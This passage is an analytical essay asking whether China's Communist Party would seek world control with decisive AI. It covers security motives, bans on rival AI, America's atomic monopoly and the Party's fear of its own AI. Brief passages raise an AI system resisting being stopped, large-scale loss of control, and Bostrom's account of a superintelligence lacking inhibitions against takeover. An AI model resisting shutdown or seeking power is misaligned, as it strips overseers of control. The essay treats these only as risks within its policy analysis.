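Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It competes with the Chinese companies it writes about, accuses them of copying American models, and asks for controls that would deprive them of chips. But Amodei lists his own industry among the dangers, and most of the facts in *2028* about surveillance in Xinjiang are well documented. The commercial interest matters more for the policy advice and for the judgment that a Chinese lead is among the gravest threats, because those depend on how Anthropic weighs the facts.

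### How a search for safety could lead to control

A better argument for expecting control doesn't require the Party to want an empire. It starts from the Party's undisputed aim of staying in power and adds three claims.

Other countries could build the same AI. Knowing that it is possible would make it easier, and they could also recruit engineers who worked on it or steal the files. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer advanced AI if China gets it first. Beijing would see every foreign laboratory as a possible source of an AI that could overthrow the Party.

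The Party also believes that foreign critics, broadcasters and democratic governments threaten its rule, and it already punishes some of them. Decisive AI would let it punish them far more thoroughly. Amodei describes a system that could read most of the world's electronic communications and list the people who disagree with a government, including those who have never said so openly.

The last claim is that decisive AI would leave even a Party that wanted only safety with little reason for restraint. Beijing now has good reasons to leave other countries alone, since aggression would bring sanctions, a hostile coalition or a nuclear war. Walt's case for restraint and Mearsheimer's doubts about global hegemony both rest largely on other countries' ability to resist, which decisive AI by definition removes.

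Decisive AI would also protect the Party, which weakens its security motive for controlling the world. A leader who can defeat any attack and detect any conspiracy has less to gain from controlling foreigners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Party values staying in power at 100 and thinks a foreign threat has a 5 percent chance of bringing it down. Controlling the world would cut that chance to 1 percent, so control is worth 4. If gaining control would bring losses of 50 from spending, war and risk, the Party holds back. If decisive AI reduces those losses to 2 but doesn't change the threat, the Party goes ahead. But if the AI also cuts the chance of being brought down to 2 percent without world control, control is worth only 1, which is less than the losses, and the Party holds back.

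Even if conquest were easy, a security-seeking Party would have reason to control the world only if some danger remained after it had become the strongest power in history. Rival AI is the most plausible such danger. Foreign critics are a weaker reason, because a newspaper in London or an exile in Washington would hardly matter to the Party if it could monitor and persuade its own citizens as effectively as Amodei fears.

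The Party has often accepted some danger to its rule in return for other benefits. For example, it lets millions of students and tourists travel to democracies every year, though some come back with unwelcome ideas. Its leaders call political security the "lifeline" of everything else, which comes close to treating the loss of power as an unlimited disaster. But a Party that acted on that view would give up almost anything to remove even a small danger.

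A temporary lead might be more dangerous to other countries than a permanent one. If China's AI kept improving itself faster than anyone else's, Beijing could wait and act only if a threat appeared. If China's lead were decisive but likely to last only a year or two, its leaders would have to decide whether to use it before it ended.

### Would a ban on rival AI be enough?

A Party worried about rival AI could stop other countries from building it without governing them. Amodei considers chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck in developing powerful AI, and only a few countries produce the most advanced ones. Beijing could take over or disable the factories in those countries and demand inspections of large data centers, while leaving Americans free to elect their own leaders.

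The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a rough precedent. Under it, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons while five kept theirs, and the five did not govern the others. But India, Pakistan and North Korea later tested bombs, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The existing nuclear powers could live with a few exceptions, but the Party might not if it thought one foreign AI might destroy it.

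Enforcing a ban can also lead to ruling a country. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, officially to disarm it of weapons that turned out not to exist, and then governed it for more than a year. A ban on advanced AI would be harder to check than a ban on weapons, since researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Inspectors who began with the largest data centers might soon want access to universities and ordinary companies, much as Balfour complained that the gateways of India kept moving further from India.

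Governing foreigners would still be a burden, and a security-minded Party would have reason to avoid it. The Party would have to settle disputes over water, wages and religion in countries where it had no supporters, and people there would blame it for the results. AI could do much of the administration and policing, which would reduce the burden but not remove it. The Party's avoidance of distant defense commitments suggests that it dislikes taking on burdens of this kind.

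A worldwide ban enforced from Beijing would still be control of the world in one important respect. Other countries would lose the means to defend themselves, and they would keep everything else only as long as the Party did not want to take it, which might change under a later leader.

### What America did with the atomic bomb

The closest historical comparison is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. It did not conquer the world, and people often cite this as evidence that a state with an overwhelming weapon may hold back, but atomic weapons were much less overwhelming then than they seem in hindsight.

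*The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of Paul Avey's 2019 book *Tempting Fate*, reports that the United States had two nuclear warheads in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. From 1946 until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry them, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target.

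The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster only about ten against an attack in Europe. American planners thought the Soviets could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and they did not expect atomic bombing alone to win the war. They planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry and then raise a large army to retake the continent.

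Some Americans wanted to attack while they could. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread, although leaders often advocated it cryptically because striking first offended a strong American ideal. The mathematician John von Neumann was more direct. In a remark quoted in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he suggested that if others wanted to bomb at five o'clock, he would ask why not at one. One participant guesses that Washington held back because killing millions without a claim of self-defense would have been politically unacceptable.

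In April 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, American officials wrote a secret strategy paper, *NSC 68*. They believed the Kremlin had a "design for world domination", yet they wrote that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force Moscow into agreements. This is strong evidence of restraint, because the officials were writing for their own government and feared their rival intensely. But they also thought their atomic force was not enough by itself to improve America's position in the Cold War. They had reasons of both weakness and principle to hold back, so we can't tell from this case how far principle alone would have restrained them.

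Bostrom uses the same history to ask what would change with much better technology. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, people hold back from bids for total power because they don't want to risk what they have, large organizations tend to split, and the attempt would take many lives and a lot of money. He was mainly explaining why a superintelligent machine might lack these inhibitions. But the summary also describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country by flipping a switch, without killing anyone. That state would avoid most of the risk and nearly all the deaths and expense that restrained Harry Truman, and it might even see disarming the others as an act of peace.

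Truman's government did try to stop its rivals from building the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled atomic energy, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Stalin refused because American allies could have outvoted him, and the United States did not go to war to impose the plan. The plan was much like a ban on rival AI, but a Party with decisive AI could force its rivals to accept one.

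The monopoly also had effects without any explicit threat. Avey finds that Soviet leaders privately feared an atomic attack and were generally cautious. In 1946 they withdrew their troops from Iran and dropped their demands for control of the Turkish Straits when they met resistance. They blockaded West Berlin in 1948 but gave up when an airlift got around the blockade. If a few dozen hard-to-deliver bombs helped make Soviet leaders that cautious, most governments would probably anticipate the wishes of a Party with decisive AI. Beijing could then come close to preeminence without issuing many orders.

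### A Party afraid of its own AI

The Party might also see decisive AI as a threat to its own power. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Party's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that Beijing feared someone outside or inside the Party would use AI "as a tool to usurp the Party's power". Shih cited a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier whom Xi trusts, said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were.

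Shih expects Beijing to assign people in government agencies and in companies that use AI to stand ready to stop it. He is almost certain that someone at DeepSeek can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has such people. One reason to do so, he said, would be the rapid spread of AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. He still expects the Party to invest heavily in AI and help companies find chips. Patel noted that officials and technology companies had adopted DeepSeek's models as fast as they could.

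If Shih is right, the Party would be slow to give its AI the powers needed to control the world. Running other countries through AI would mean giving it weapons, access to communications and authority to act faster than officials could check. The few people who operated such a system could also turn it against Xi. He has purged generals he promoted, which suggests he would distrust these operators too. A leader with this problem might keep his best AI under tight control in Beijing and use it mainly to watch his colleagues.

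The same fear of losing control makes foreign AI look worse to the Party than Chinese AI. The Party has at least some authority over a company in Hangzhou, but none over one in San Francisco. If Shih is right, the Party is less likely to seek worldwide rule and more likely to try to ban rival AI.

The brakes Shih describes are also mostly political. People who can stop a chatbot from spreading forbidden content may be unable to stop a system that is smarter than they are and resists being stopped. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. The Party could therefore be sincerely cautious about AI and still lose control of it. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control among the ways advanced AI could change the balance of power.

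### How much does past restraint show?

Skeptics of the AI race often answer that China simply isn't an aggressive country. They point out that it has a single treaty ally, has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and spends about 1.7 percent of its output on its military, half the American share. They also say that it attacks only countries on its borders and doesn't try to overthrow foreign governments. In their view, fear of a Chinese lead mixes up three different outcomes:

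- Beijing takes over Western governments.
- China becomes so rich and admired that other countries copy its system.
- The Party becomes too strong for anyone else to overthrow.

The last of these would threaten only people who had hoped to overthrow it.

The distinction is useful, and politicians often do conflate these outcomes when they talk about the AI race. But parts of China's record don't fit the skeptics' account as well as they suggest. In 1974 China fought South Vietnam, with which it shared no land border, for the Paracel Islands, and under Mao it armed rebels against several Asian governments. A country that attacked only its neighbors could also still conquer a good deal of territory, especially if, like China, it had 14 of them on land.

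The more serious reply is that restraint by a weak state shows little about what it would do if it were strong, and for decades China could not have won a war far from its coast. In 1895 the United States had a small army that rarely left its own continent. Three years later it used its modern navy to win a short war against Spain and took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico, though it had not announced plans for an overseas empire.

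Taken too far, this reply would make any country's peaceful behavior worthless as evidence. China is already much stronger than some of its neighbors, yet it settled with Tajikistan for a small part of the land it had claimed. But in places where the Party had complete power, it did not relax once the danger had passed. In Xinjiang, officials detained as many as a million people from 2017 onward, although few attacks had occurred there in the previous two years. In Hong Kong, the authorities kept arresting opponents long after the protests of 2019 had ended.

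The Party's conduct in Xinjiang and Hong Kong is the best available guide to how it behaves when it has nothing to fear from resistance, and that conduct is discouraging. But Beijing regards both as Chinese territory, where it sees disloyalty as a direct challenge to its rule. It could easily overwhelm Laos, but it has built a railway and a training center there and left the government in place. How the Party would use decisive AI depends partly on whether its leaders would come to see opposition abroad as a challenge to their rule, as they do in Hong Kong, or would leave foreign governments in place, as they have in Laos.

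### Which uncertainty matters more?

A simple calculation shows how the dispute about the Party's aims relates to the argument about security. Suppose that a Party with hegemonic aims and decisive AI would seek control of the world with probability 0.9, an invented figure that allows for the Party holding back because it distrusts its own AI. Suppose that a Party seeking only security would do so with probability *x*. If *h* is the probability that the Party's aims are hegemonic, the total probability that it would seek control is 0.9*h* + *x*(1 − *h*).

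| Chance that aims are hegemonic (*h*) | Total if *x* = 0.1 | Total if *x* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If *x* is 0.6, raising the chance of hegemonic aims from 10 to 50 percent raises the total only from 0.63 to 0.75. Someone who agrees with Kang and colleagues about China's aims would then have almost as much reason to fear a decisive Chinese lead as someone who agrees with Doshi. If *x* is 0.1, the same change raises the total from 0.18 to 0.50, and the argument about Party documents matters a great deal.

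The value of *x* depends heavily on what counts as control. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a security-seeking Party would decide it could not tolerate rival AI, and a 75 percent chance that it would then trust its own AI enough to act abroad. The chance of a worldwide ban on rival AI would be 0.6. If a Party that imposed the ban had a one in six chance of going on to rule other countries, the chance of worldwide rule would be 0.1. On those assumptions, the two columns would describe the same Party under different definitions of control, a ban on rival AI in one and government by Beijing in the other.

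Other people would choose different numbers, and nobody has observed a state in this position. But the exercise shows that evidence about slogans, bases and loans can't settle how the Party would use decisive AI, because that evidence bears mostly on *h*. The Party's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and Shih's account of its fears bear on *x*.

### Would Washington act differently?

Most of the argument from security applies to any country. An American government with decisive AI would also worry that a rival might build it, and could prevent this just as easily. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. A government that believes its rival could gain such dominance has reason to seek it for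 itself.

Some Americans say openly what they would do with a lead. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies with predominant AI could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, and he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside. In an earlier essay, which Mateusz quotes, he proposed sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. He means to defend free societies, but a Party official would see a plan to use AI against his regime. The official might conclude that Beijing could be safe only if it gained the lead first.

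The argument about critics abroad applies mainly to the Party. An American president does not risk losing office because a professor in Shanghai criticizes him, and the Constitution does not depend on American companies erasing words from their websites. A security-seeking Washington would therefore have reason to ban rival AI but much less reason to police foreigners' opinions. American leaders also face elections, courts and a press that can expose what they do, although Amodei warns that AI could weaken such safeguards by letting a few people do what once required thousands.

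But China has not fought a major war since 1979. Since then, the United States has overthrown governments in Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in January 2026 it seized the president of Venezuela. Countries whose governments Washington dislikes could reasonably fear an American lead in AI more than a Chinese one, while people who publicly criticize the Party could reasonably fear a Chinese lead more.

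Each government would also have to act on its guess about the other before anyone had a decisive lead. Mateusz warns that a country expecting its rival to gain such a lead might attack before that happens. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether to intervene before China reaches human-level AI, and Chinese planners have good reason to do the same for the United States.
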